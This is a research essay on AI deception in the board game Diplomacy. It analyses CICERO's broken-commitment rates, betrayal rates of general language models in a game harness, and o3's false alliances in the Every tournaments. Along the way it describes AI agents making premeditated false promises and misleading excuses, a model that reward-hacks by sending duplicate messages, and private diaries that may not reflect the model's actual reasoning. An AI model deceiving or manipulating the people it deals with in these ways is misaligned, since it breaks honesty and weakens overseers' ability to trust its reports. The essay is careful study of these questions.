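| CICERO to humans | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| Humans to humans | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Humans to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |

CICERO broke its word to humans at half the rate that humans broke theirs to each other. If messages were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. But messages in the same game aren't independent, and players in a few of the 69 human seats who habitually broke their word could have raised the human rate considerably, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

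Counting broken commitments per message also favours CICERO, because it sent about 205 messages per seat in a game, compared with 107 for a human. Per seat, it broke almost as many commitments as a human did (1.3 per game compared with 1.4).

Which comparison is fairer depends on whether CICERO's extra messages were real negotiation or padding. About 8% of both CICERO's and the humans' messages tried to persuade the recipient to make a particular move, which suggests that CICERO's were no emptier than the humans'. CICERO therefore probably made more promises than a human and kept a larger share of them. Over a whole game, a neighbouring player could still expect about as many broken promises from CICERO as from a person.

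The study doesn't report how many promises the players made, so none of these rates is a share of promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a study of general language models, does calculate its rates as shares of promises, and its averages run from 35% to 51%. Those figures can't be meaningfully compared with CICERO's 0.76%.

### How reliable is the count?

The researchers tested their detector on 4,792 messages that experts had also read. It flagged 39 as broken commitments, and the experts considered 20 of those to be lies, which gives a precision of 0.51. The experts found 28 lies in total, so recall was 0.71.

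About half of the broken commitments in the table may be false alarms. In one case, Turkey asked Italy to retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy answered, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged." The parser recorded this as a promise to move to Serbia. It also sometimes produced made-up orders when a player replied with only "Sure".

If these errors affected humans and CICERO equally, both rates would be about 40% too high and CICERO's would still be half the human one. But the paper doesn't give separate accuracy figures for the two. If the detector was right about 66% of the messages it flagged from CICERO and only 32% of those it flagged from humans, its overall precision would still be 0.51, but both corrected rates would be about 0.42% of messages. CICERO writes its messages from a list of orders, so its promises may well be easier to parse than a person's, but that alone seems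 unlikely to make the detector twice as precise. CICERO probably did break fewer promises per message, but "half as many" is a rough figure.

The recall of 0.71 is also of limited reassurance because it measures agreement with experts rather than with the people who wrote the messages. In a sample of 1,611 messages from humans, the senders had labelled 75 as lies. The experts agreed on three of those and labelled as lies 13 other messages that the senders hadn't.

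Some of that disagreement comes from players changing their minds. A human playing England told Germany "Yeah I am holding London", labelled the message as true, and then moved the army to Edinburgh. A human playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, also labelled that as true, and then moved in. The detector flagged both. CICERO's designers expected it to break promises in the same way.

### Deception that the detector misses

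A promise of an alliance doesn't specify an order, so the detector can't check it. In one game, CICERO, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance to the human playing Italy, who replied "Of course!" but was lying. The detector also looks back only one message, so it misses agreements that players reach over a longer conversation. For example, France and Germany agreed over many messages to demilitarize their border, and Germany then moved into Ruhr.

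These gaps probably leave out a lot of human lying. Only about a third of the lies that Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted from all-human games were about moves, so the true rate of deception between humans may be much higher than 1.5%.

CICERO sometimes misled people without breaking a promise. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on its development, describes one way it did this in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). When CICERO had decided to stab a player, it often stopped writing to them. It drafted messages that were honest about its intentions, but the filter for strategic value rejected them all. On the next turn it quite often opened with something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". According to Zijlstra, this worked surprisingly well as long as CICERO didn't repeat it on the same person. The victim often took the move for an honest mistake and kept cooperating.

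Zijlstra's explanation doesn't quite fit Meta's published design, in which the value filter dropped only the worst three of eight drafts, though other filters may have removed the rest. The excuse is easy to explain, since people often write it after a silence. But it was false and it helped CICERO, and neither the excuse nor the silence before it would count as a broken commitment.

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) records a similar deflection by CICERO, which was advising human players. A human playing Italy had just taken Warsaw from Russia, and Russia asked why. CICERO suggested replying, "I thought you were lying." The player ignored the advice and asked Turkey for help defending Warsaw.

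The study supports the fairly narrow claim that CICERO broke fewer specific promises per message than human players did. The detector can't establish Wongkamjan and colleagues' broader conclusion that humans are more deceptive than CICERO, though it may be true.

### Players suspected CICERO more

The human players had the opposite impression. They judged 14.4% of CICERO's messages to be lies (1,005 of 6,960), compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans (162 of 2,276). In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, and 17% said the same of the AI players.

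Players were poor at telling which messages were lies. Humans labelled 45 of their messages to each other as lies, and the recipients suspected five of these. Recipients also suspected 157 messages that the senders hadn't labelled as lies. In a sample of 1,868 messages that humans had received, players suspected 289, and the experts thought five of those were lies.

Knowing about the bots may have made everyone more suspicious. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, where all the players were human, recipients suspected a little over 4% of messages in the nine games used for training. CICERO also gave people reasons other than lying to distrust it. It contradicted itself when its plan changed and sometimes wrote things that made no sense given the board, which would look dishonest in a human player.

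Players apparently got better at spotting CICERO as a game went on. Their average F-score, which combines how many bots they found with how often their accusations were right, rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end. Even people playing CICERO for the first time reached 0.77. These final scores are less impressive given that a typical human faced four bots among six opponents. Calling all six bots would score 0.80, if the score treats finding bots as the goal. Still, CICERO no longer passed as human the way it had in Meta's league.

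CICERO was also less persuasive than human players. Humans followed 10.9% of its suggestions that weren't already in their plans, compared with 21.1% of those from other humans. CICERO was also harder to persuade than humans were. Suggestions from humans changed its orders 8.6% of the time, and those from other copies of CICERO did so 7.0% of the time. The persuasion detector was more accurate than the one for broken commitments, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72.

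### Did humans lie more to CICERO?

Humans labelled 273 of their messages to CICERO as lies and 45 of their messages to other humans. The paper reports these as 3.7% and 0.6%, which makes it look as if people lied six times as readily to a bot. But both percentages divide by all 7,395 messages that humans sent, and humans sent more than twice as many to CICERO as to each other. Dividing by the messages each kind of recipient actually got gives a different picture:

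- To CICERO: 273 of 5,151, or 5.3%
- To other humans: 45 of 2,276, or 2.0%

People lied to CICERO about 2.7 times as often as they lied to other people. (The message counts by recipient add up to slightly more than the total, but the difference is too small to matter.) The researchers think people lied to CICERO more because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge. That was a reasonable guess, since CICERO's value function took no account of what anyone had said.

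According to USC Viterbi's account of the study, humans lied more to CICERO once they had recognised it as an AI. The published counts don't show this, because they sort messages by the actual recipient, not by who the sender thought it was. Humans also broke commitments to CICERO slightly less often than to each other, which is odd given the extra lies. Perhaps they lied to CICERO mostly about alliances and third parties, which the detector doesn't detect.

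### Did CICERO win by talking?

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good. Wins per seat are a more useful comparison, at 20% for CICERO and 6% for humans. For each of the seven powers, CICERO also finished with more supply centres on average than humans did. The gap was largest for Austria (7.9 centres against 1.0) and smallest for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

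To find out how much talking contributed, Wongkamjan and colleagues had CICERO play 180 games against itself. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages and the other four played in silence. The researchers varied what the three could send, with 60 games for each version:

- ordinary English, as in CICERO's normal play
- only messages with content about moves that the parser could read
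- random messages from old human games, matched for sender, recipient and year

They then estimated how many supply centres each version of CICERO's communication was worth, compared with sending old messages at random. The best version, which was limited to moves, added about 0.2 centres (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), and no version was measurably better than random messages. Playing as France instead of Russia, the average power, added 2.8 centres, 14 times the estimated effect of the best version.

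This is good evidence that CICERO could play well without saying anything sensible, but weaker evidence that its messages never helped. The comparison was with random messages, not silence, and the interval allows an advantage of 0.9 centres, which would be worth having when the average player ends with about five. The bigger problem is that the listeners were copies of CICERO, which hardly responded to suggestions. People might have responded more. The researchers planned five to ten further games against humans with CICERO restricted to messages about moves, which would have been a better test.

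The advice experiment comes closer to testing CICERO's messages on people. In 12 games, Gu and colleagues randomly gave human players CICERO's suggested moves, its suggested messages, both or neither, changing the assignment every turn. Suggested moves helped players slightly and suggested messages alone hurt them, but players who got both gained the most. CICERO's messages seem to have helped players who also saw its suggested moves, though experienced players accepted only 3.4% of the messages, so the benefit may have come from reading them rather than sending them. CICERO won eight of these games while probably holding about half the seats, a less dominant result than before, against opponents who often had its advice.

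### A low rate and the transcripts

Wongkamjan and colleagues' figures are compatible with the deceptions that Park and colleagues found in Meta's transcripts. If CICERO broke commitments at the same 0.76% rate in the 40 league games that Bakhtin and colleagues reported, it broke about 40 promises, or about one per game. That count would exclude some of the published cases, such as the claimed phone call with a girlfriend, because CICERO didn't promise an order in them.

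The low rate also doesn't rule out premeditation. The researchers ran CICERO themselves and had access to its intents, so they could have compared each of its 53 broken promises to humans with the plan behind it. Unfortunately, they didn't publish that comparison, which would be the one most relevant to the dispute about the North Sea.

The study is stronger evidence against the idea that CICERO won by lying. Park said in a statement quoted by Live Science's *'Master of deception'* that Meta had "failed to train its AI to win honestly". If he meant only that CICERO sometimes deceived people on its way to winning, the transcripts support him, but the 24 games make it hard to believe that it won because of deception. CICERO beat opponents who knew there were bots in the game, thought one in seven of its messages was a lie and mostly ignored its suggestions.

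Caution is still needed because a stab takes only one false promise at the right moment, so even one broken promise per game could decide some games. Nobody has measured how many centres CICERO gained by breaking its promises. Conditions were also much better for lying in Meta's league, where CICERO was the only agent among people who thought it was human. In the later games, it usually played with three other copies of itself, all planning in the same way, and some of its success may have come from sharing their habits.

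## How do general language models play Diplomacy, and how are their broken promises counted?

General language models play Diplomacy by reading a text description of the game and writing messages, private notes and orders. Nobody has trained them for the game, and a single model does what CICERO divided among a planner, a language model and a set of filters. Unlike CICERO, a general model can promise England support before it has chosen any orders, and nothing checks the promise against a plan before England reads it.

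In the main study of general language models playing Diplomacy, four models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average. Many of these may not be betrayals, because the count includes orders the model got wrong and probably some offers the other player turned down. The models' private diaries are better evidence of what they planned, but they are also imperfect.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) prompted GPT-4 to play a variant of Diplomacy that rewards players for keeping fewer units than their supply centres allow, and ran games in which one or two powers set out to exploit the rest. *Richelieu* (2024) combined planning, negotiation and a memory that the agent built by playing against itself. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model, training it further for this game. These earlier agents needed either a leading model or extra training. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, which Alex Duffy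 and six colleagues released in August 2025 and published in March 2026, showed that much smaller models could finish full games without extra training, for about $1 a game.

### From a map to a page of text

The paper's main product is a harness, software that describes the game to a language model, collects its messages and orders, and runs the match. Describing the game was the hard part. According to Duffy (2025), in *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*, the first version gave the models tables of every territory, unit and possible move, and the tables grew every turn. Games froze, and the models made random moves, many of them illegal. Then Samuel Paech, a team member, asked whether a person could play from that description. A person obviously couldn't, so the team rewrote it in plain text.

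The new text describes what is around each of the model's units. For example, an Italian army in Venice comes with a note that an Austrian fleet is in neighboring Trieste and an Austrian army is three moves away in Vienna. The model also gets recent orders and their results, its goals, its recent diary entries and its ratings of the other powers.

A turn with movement then goes through three stages:

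1. **Messages.** All the models write at the same time, to one power or to everyone. The main tests had three rounds of messages per turn, so a model could read the replies and write again.
2. **Diary.** Each model summarises the talks, updates its goals and rates every other power from enemy (−2) to ally (2). It also writes down what it intends to order, including the moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them".
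3. **Orders.** The model writes out its reasoning, followed by an order for each unit.

If a model takes more than 30 seconds or writes an invalid order, the harness prompts it again. If the retry also fails, the unit holds. The same harness ran the public matches of Every's *AI Diplomacy*, where each model could send up to five messages per negotiation phase.

The harness prompts the model for a plan only after it has finished negotiating. The model may well have a plan earlier, and it has access to its old goals and diary entries while it negotiates, but nothing requires it to decide on its orders before it makes promises about them.

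### What the prompts say about winning

The standard prompt gives each model the goal of "world domination by controlling 18 supply centers" and instructs it to expand aggressively. The prompt for writing orders adds, "Nothing else will do." The published prompts contain no advice to lie and no request for honesty. The researchers describe them as minimal, to avoid biasing the models. That seems fair about tactics, but a model given only the goal of 18 centres has no reason to value a promise except as a way of getting them.

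Small models kept ordering their units to hold, so the researchers wrote three increasingly aggressive prompts. The share of holds in Mistral-Small's orders fell from 58.9% to 45.8%, then 40.8%, then 24.1%. The last prompt included the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE. MOVES = VICTORY". With that prompt, another small model, Devstral-Small, won nine out of ten games as France, compared with three out of ten on the standard prompt.

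The mildest of the three prompts told models to support their own attacks first and their allies' moves second. A model that follows this advice will sometimes break a promise of support without planning to deceive anyone. The paper doesn't compare betrayal rates between prompts, though the prompt could easily affect those rates as much as the model does.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also changed how a model played by changing only its prompt. They first trained one Qwen3 model in the same harness and looked for behaviours that became more or less common as it improved. They then described ten of these behaviours to a Qwen3 model without this training, playing France, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.65. The evidence is a bit weaker than they suggest, because they report ten games with each prompt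 but their test statistic matches 20. With ten, the result would be borderline statistically significant.

### Replaying one moment

Full games use a lot of text and vary widely, so the harness can also restore a single turn and replay it 30 to 120 times with one thing changed. This method, called Critical State Analysis, uses about an eightieth of the text that the same number of full games would need.

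They used it to find out why so many orders failed. Explaining support and giving twelve worked examples helped Devstral-Small write successful orders overall, but made little difference to its support orders.

They also used it to test persuasion. In the restored position, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one turn of talks to change their minds by a method the researchers chose. Mistral-Small played all the other powers, and an attempt counted as a success if its notes then rated Turkey more favorably, whatever moves it ordered. Lying succeeded only 11% of the time, which was more often than reason or appeals to empathy and fairness but less often than a fake administrator's command, which succeeded 31% of the time. Because the researchers told the model to lie, the experiment can't show how often a model would choose to.

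Researchers could also use replays to test for premeditation, much as they could rerun CICERO's planner to test its promise about the North Sea. They would have to ask the model for its planned orders just before it made the promise, and the paper doesn't report this step.

### Counting the promises

To measure reliability, the researchers had Kimi-K2, Qwen3, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Mistral-Small each play France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out the promises in France's messages. When it found several candidates, the researchers kept the one with the highest confidence rating. Another copy then compared each promise with France's next orders and marked it as kept or broken. The betrayal rate is the share of promises marked as broken.

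The judge sorted promises into four types: defence (not attacking someone, or protecting them), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), joint attacks, and support for another power's units. Each cell below gives the betrayal rate, with that type's share of the model's promises in brackets.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% (13.3%) | 29.9% (30.4%) | 61.6% (47.9%) | 71.8% (8.4%) | 51.2% |
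| Mistral-Small | 28.7% (27.8%) | 23.2% (31.9%) | 78.1% (5.4%) | 76.0% (35.0%) | about 46% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% (7.9%) | 25.3% (48.8%) | 62.3% (25.6%) | 74.4% (17.7%) | about 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% (14.7%) | 10.4% (41.8%) | 59.8% (25.2%) | 65.8% (18.3%) | 35.2% |

The paper gives overall rates only for the highest and lowest models. The two approximate figures follow from the rest of the table.

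All four models broke promises of support and joint attack most often. The researchers take this as a sign that the models understand the strategic disadvantage of keeping some promises, so they keep the easy ones and break those that would limit their options. But the pattern could also arise because some promises can be kept in more ways than others. Only one order would keep France's promise of support, while almost any order that isn't an attack would keep its promise of neutrality. A program that chose its orders at random would also break most of its promises of support and keep most of its promises of neutrality.

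Mistral-Small's figures fit this explanation. On the standard prompt it ordered more than half of its units to hold, and it had the highest betrayal rates for both joint attacks and support. It may have broken those promises simply by leaving its units where they were.

Kimi-K2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash broke promises of joint attack at almost the same rate, but Kimi-K2 broke promises of defence and neutrality more than twice as often. Kimi-K2 also promised joint attacks more often, but this explains only a small part of the gap in overall rates, because with Gemini-2.5-Flash's mix of promises it would still have broken about 48%. Breaking a promise not to attack usually takes a deliberate order against the other player, so Kimi-K2's higher rate of broken neutrality promises is the best sign in the table that it was more treacherous.

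Such cases are a minority of the broken promises, though. Broken promises of defence and neutrality make up about 7% of all the promises Gemini-2.5-Flash made, and 15% or 16% of those made by each of the other three models. In the other broken promises, France had offered help and didn't give it.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) used a different game and found an even bigger gap between mismatches and betrayals. Agents declared what they would do next, and 44% of the declarations were false even when the agents had no permission to lie. Most of these were threats the agent didn't carry out, or attacks on someone other than the announced target. Declaring peace and then attacking made up only 0.4% to 2% of declarations.

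### When a broken promise isn't a betrayal

Suppose France sincerely promises to support England's attack on Ruhr but writes the order incorrectly. The engine rejects the order, the retry also fails, and the harness makes the army hold. The judge has instructions to count a failure to provide promised support as a broken promise, so it records France's mistake as a betrayal.

This probably happened fairly often. In the researchers' main benchmark, the engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders, depending on the model, and the researchers describe support orders as frequently invalid. Support for another power is especially hard to order correctly. The paper's main text describes a prompt that lists every legal move, but according to the published order prompt, the list leaves out support for other powers' units, and the model has to work those orders out from the map. The paper doesn't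 give an error rate for them. The rate would have to be very high to explain all of the 66% to 76% of support promises that the models broke, but such errors could explain a good part of them.

Models also make promises that nobody could keep. In one game, o3, an OpenAI model playing Russia, told Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, that if it disbanded its fleet in Syria, it would not be "pestered in any future games". Kimi-K2 agreed to give the order. But the harness doesn't carry promises over to other games, and the rules don't let a player disband a unit in a movement turn. *Empty Commitments* (2026) calls promises that rely on an ability the agent lacks "empty commitments" and treats them separately from promises that models break for gain, but the Diplomacy judge has no such category.

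The judge's prompt also defines promises broadly, counting phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements. If France writes "Let's attack Ruhr together", England refuses and France then does something else, the judge could record a broken promise. The same could happen with a conditional offer when the other player doesn't meet the condition, because the prompt asks the judge to look at the sender's actions. The judge could also record a promise about next year as broken, because it checks only the next set of orders.

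Checking only the next orders can also miss a betrayal. In autumn 1906 of another game, Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded that Italy pull back two armies and offered to discuss a demilitarized zone in the Alps. Italy did everything France asked. France invaded three movement turns later, in spring 1908. A judge that had only the autumn 1906 orders would have missed the invasion.

The researchers tested whether the judge, GPT-4o, was consistent on the cases it sees, but not whether it was accurate. They ran it on 50 messages at three settings for randomness, and its answers agreed 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.5, implying that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement. Because they compared GPT-4o only with itself, the test would not detect a consistent error, such as always mistaking a refused proposal for a promise.

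*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) reports a more convincing check on a related task. Three experts labelled 128 Diplomacy messages for tactics such as apologies, reassurance and talk of moves, and the researchers compared the labels from several smaller models with the experts' labels. Agreement was moderate on average and depended heavily on the prompt. The models recognised apologies and compliments well but did less well on messages about moves, which are most likely to contain promises.

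Eight games per model is also a small sample, because promises within a game aren't independent and rates varied widely between games for every model except Kimi-K2. The paper doesn't give margins of error and calls the analysis preliminary. The tested models played only as France, mostly against weak opponents. The choice of opponents could matter a lot for Kimi-K2, which bullied Devstral-Small but gave up Constantinople to o3 despite having a reasonable defence. Each example comes from a single game, but they are a reason to doubt that Kimi-K2 would break 51% of its promises regardless of opponent.

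The researchers also did not measure a human rate by the same method, though they could have run their judges on old games between people. Without that rate, it is hard to know whether 51% is high.

### What a diary can show

A model's diary might distinguish premeditated deception from a change of mind, which its orders alone can't do. But each entry covers a whole turn, so the diary is less precise than the labels players gave their own messages in *It Takes Two to Lie*, and what an entry shows depends on when the model wrote it.

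The clearest evidence that France planned to break its promise to support England into Ruhr would be an entry France wrote before making the promise, such as "Persuade England to attack Ruhr, then take Belgium." If France then offered the support and took Belgium, its own entry would show that the deception was premeditated.

An entry written after the talks is weaker evidence of premeditation. If France writes "I told England I would support Ruhr, but I will take Belgium", it had decided to break its promise before it wrote its orders. But because there are three rounds of messages, France could have meant the promise in the first round and changed its mind when Italy wrote in the last. The reasoning that comes with the orders is weaker evidence still, because it is written even later.

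The researchers call Kimi-K2's invasion calculated aggression and quote its private diary, which notes that the French army in Tuscany "is positioned to threaten Italy" and proposes moving it to Rome. The entry does show that the attack was deliberate. But it describes an army already in Tuscany, and France only announced that move in its autumn 1906 message, so the entry must have been written after the deal. It can't show whether Kimi-K2 was planning to invade when it made its offer.

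Asking for the plan first solves most of this problem. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five models play six simple games for ten rounds. In every round, each model privately wrote down its plan, then announced a move to the others, then made its move. This gives a premeditation rate:

PR = (broken announcements that already differed from the private plan) ÷ (all broken announcements)

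If a model breaks ten announcements, and its plan already differed from the announcement in eight of those cases, its premeditation rate is 80%. The rate excludes cases where the final move matched neither the plan nor the announcement.

More than 90% of broken announcements were premeditated in the games where models broke them most. But only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements were premeditated in a game where everyone would lose unless one player volunteered to make a sacrifice. Planned false announcements weren't always harmful, either. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama-4-Maverick agents kept announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one, which left all five of them better off.

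A Diplomacy harness could do the same by asking for planned orders before each round of messages. But the question might itself suggest deception to the model. Shi and colleagues asked each model for its intended action and its planned announcement separately, which hints that the two might differ. The phrase "whether you intend to fulfil them" in the Diplomacy prompt similarly hints that the model might not keep its promises.

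### Does the diary drive the orders?

Shi and colleagues call their figure a self-reported rate because a private plan is also text the model generates, and it may not reflect the process that picks the model's action. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) makes the same point about written reasoning in general. It counts an explanation as faithful only if it identifies the factors that caused the decision and correctly describes how they combined, so reasoning can be logical and persuasive but still unfaithful.

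A model's Diplomacy diary might not show why it chose its orders. Human writing about the game is full of schemes, so the model might imitate that writing and describe a scheme when its orders had a simpler basis, such as Belgium having no support. It could also write a friendly entry and then attack.

There is some reason to trust the diary more than an explanation written after the fact, because the model reads it before writing its orders. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. The diary prompt warns the model that it won't see the full log of the talks when it chooses its orders, so it should need its notes to remember what it agreed. However, one of the published templates for the order stage has a space for that turn's messages, so the model may need its notes less than the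 warning suggests. It also needs them only for facts and plans, so it could still choose its orders if the diary gave a false account of its motives.

Training can also fill a diary with text that has no purpose. Yan and colleagues gave their model one point during training for each centre it gained and 0.02 points for each message it sent in movement turns. The model learned to earn points by sending duplicate messages, and it also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. The reward had no term for keeping promises either.

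Yan and colleagues also used language models to summarise the run and suggest what had changed during training. One suggestion concerned offers of pacts to powers that the model was secretly planning to attack. But giving judge models this suggestion didn't make them significantly better at telling early excerpts from late ones, so there is no good evidence that training changed the behaviour. The excerpts were only 250 tokens long, which is often too short to include both a pact and a hidden plan.

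Researchers could test whether the diary affects France's orders by editing it. They could restore the moment before France writes its orders, replace "I will take Belgium" with "I will support England", and replay the turn 30 times with each version. If the orders changed with the entry, that would show that the diary influences them. If France took Belgium either way, its stated plan would be weak evidence. This test would cost a few dollars with Critical State Analysis, but the paper doesn't report one.

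Another approach is to examine a model's internal states instead of its text. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) found that the internal states of language-model agents differed between runs that would end honestly and runs that would end in deception, well before the decisive act. Changing those states made the agents behave more honestly, so the states seem to play some part in the behaviour. Outsiders can access the internals of Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and Mistral-Small, but not those of Gemini-2.5-Flash, so they can't use this approach on it.

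## Which frontier models lied and betrayed in the tournaments of 2025 and 2026?

OpenAI's o3 has the best-documented record of deception in the matches that the technology publication Every ran in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gained a reputation in the same matches for refusing to betray anyone, but there is little evidence for it. An older Claude model attacked a neighbour it had just promised to leave alone. In September 2026, a chart on X ranked Claude models highest for lying and betrayal. No account of the chart's method is known, so it can't show that Claude has changed.

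### The matches of June 2025

Every entered 18 models, seven to a game, and streamed the games on Twitch. Four of the models came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and three from Google. Under Every's published rules, the only way to win is to be the first to own 18 supply centres.

In a newsletter that June, Every (2025) described dozens of games, some 36 hours long. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025), a news report based on an essay by the organiser Alex Duffy, reports 15 games. It describes o3 as the overwhelming winner and reports one win for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came close to winning more than once.

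Fifteen seven-player games have 105 seats, so 18 models would average fewer than six games each. A model of average strength would win about one game in seven, so one win for Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for R1 is roughly what luck would produce. o3's lead is harder to explain by luck, although Firstpost doesn't give its number of wins.

In its launch announcement, Every called o3 a "master manipulator" and wrote that Claude Opus 4 "refused to betray anyone", even when losing. These are the organisers' summaries of games they watched, and they don't include betrayal rates like those in the later harness study. Checking them requires reading the models' diaries, messages and orders.

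### o3's false alliances

In one game, according to Every, o3 played Italy and told Germany, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they were allies while it arranged Germany's downfall. It kept different players believing different stories for more than 40 game years. In another sequence, o3 led a coalition to stop Gemini 2.5 Pro, which looked likely to win. At the same time, o3 secretly protected Germany from elimination, then turned and won the game.

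The newsletter quotes no messages, diary entries or orders for either episode. The second may also not have involved deception. A player often has good reason to keep a beaten rival alive, because otherwise the other attackers take its centres and become the next threat. o3 deceived its partners only if it let them believe that it wanted to eliminate Germany.

The diary is better evidence. Firstpost reports that o3 privately wrote that it had deliberately misled Germany, again played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was prepared to "exploit German collapse". If the report is accurate, o3 admitted to lying, and the entry refers to an attack that hadn't happened yet. Firstpost doesn't include the messages or orders, so readers can't tell whether o3 wrote the entry before or after its promises to Germany, or which broken promise it relates to.

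o3 wasn't alone in planning against its partners. Duffy published a screenshot of diaries and relationship scores from a game in which, by his description, o3 as Italy and Gemini 2.5 Flash as France were plotting to betray each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash later had the lowest betrayal rate of the four models in the harness study. Firstpost also passes on Duffy's surprise at how well Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, planned its betrayals.

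### Claude Opus 4 and the promised draw

In its best-known episode, Claude Opus 4 was the victim of a betrayal. It began as an ally of Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Firstpost, o3 persuaded Claude to switch sides with the prospect of a four-way draw, then betrayed and eliminated it on the way to winning.

Every's rules didn't allow draws. If o3 knew this, its offer of a draw was a lie, whatever it planned to do next. But ordinary Diplomacy allows shared draws, and o3 was presumably trained on a lot of text about it. o3 may have assumed that a draw was possible, meant the offer, and dropped it once it saw a way to win. The quoted diary entries don't show which explanation is right.

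The same doubt applies to Claude. Every attributed its behaviour to collaborative instincts that the Claude models couldn't abandon even when survival required deception. But a player who thinks draws are possible, and who sees one power close to the 18 centres needed to win, has an ordinary competitive reason to accept a four-way draw. Claude may have been mistaken about the rules or about o3, rather than unusually collaborative.

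The episode is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone, because it left its alliance with Gemini 2.5 Pro to join a coalition against that model. The withdrawal was honest if Claude Opus 4 announced it to Gemini 2.5 Pro first, but an attack without warning could fairly be called a stab.

### Threats and a near win

R1 became famous for the sentence "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." Nobody had prompted that threat, as Duffy stresses in his Every essay, but the published version of the harness's standard prompt does instruct models to expand aggressively.

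R1's threat would be a lie only if R1 had no plan to attack, and the accounts of the match don't include its orders for that turn. A sincere threat helps the victim, who can then defend, whereas a stab depends on surprise. Every also noticed that R1's manner changed with the country it was playing, which suggests that some of its ferocity was role-play. None of this shows that R1 is more or less honest than the other models.

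Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in these stories mainly as o3's target. Playing as Germany, it got so far ahead that o3 organised a coalition against it. Firstpost credits Gemini's one win to alliances and fast attacks. The published episodes show o3 deceiving Gemini, but they don't show Gemini breaking a promise.

### One game, with promises beside orders

The fullest record of who broke which promises comes from a game that Every's project ran on 17 May 2025, before the public launch. *Diplomacy Game Analysis* (2025), a report in the project's code repository, compares agreements with the orders that followed. o3 played Germany and appears to have won, judging by the name of the results folder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model than Claude Opus 4, played Italy.

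The report sorts 228 moments into 84 betrayals, 101 collaborations and 43 cases of playing both sides, and scores each out of ten. Nine of the ten highest-scoring moments are betrayals or cases of playing both sides. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was responsible for five of them, o3 for two, and o4-mini and Qwen3 for one each. Taken at face value, this ranking makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet the most treacherous player, although Claude became known for honesty that same spring.

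The labels don't deserve to be taken at face value. A language model seems to have written them, and several fall apart when compared with the map:

| Turn | Player | Promise | What happened | Clear broken promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1901 | Qwen3 (Austria) | The fleet in Trieste will stay defensive | It moved to Albania | Doubtful |
| Spring 1902 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Italy) | Peace with Austria, including over Trieste | Venice attacked and took Trieste | Yes |
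| Winter 1907 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Italy) | None quoted | Listed as the elimination of Austria | No |
| Autumn 1908 and autumn 1909 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Italy) | Rumania will support Germany from Galicia into Warsaw | Rumania held | No, the promise was impossible |
| Autumn 1911 | o4-mini (France) | Its fleets will stay on defence | A fleet moved into Tuscany | Yes |
| Spring 1912 | o3 (Germany) | Galicia will withdraw to Silesia | Galicia moved to Budapest | Yes |
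| Autumn 1914 | o3 (Germany) | Silesia will hold | Silesia took Warsaw, with support from Prussia | Yes |

The two failures in Rumania both scored ten out of ten. *Diplomacy Game Analysis* attributes the collapse of Germany's attacks on Warsaw to them. But a unit can support a move only into a province that it could enter itself, and Rumania doesn't border Warsaw, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't have kept its word. o3 was counting on the support, and neither it nor the labeler appears to have noticed that the support was impossible. The harness makes a unit hold when its order is invalid, so the recorded hold doesn't show what Claude tried to do. Claude had been talking to Turkey about working against Germany in 1909 and may not have wanted to help, but the order can't show that.

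The winter entry is odder, because players only build and remove units in winter, so nobody could have attacked then. The label of a broken alliance is based on a passing reference to an "erstwhile Habsburg ally". Austria's fleet may well have been heading for Greece rather than Italy, since Albania borders Greece, a neutral supply centre at the start of the game.

*Diplomacy Game Analysis* lists the attack on Trieste twice, under different headings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly reassured Austria that their peace held while discussing with Russia an attack on Austria, and then it took Trieste. CICERO's promise about the North Sea followed the same pattern, in which the AI makes an agreement with one neighbour and reassures the victim. Claude might have claimed that Austria broke the peace first by moving its fleet, but that would explain the attack but not the reassurances.

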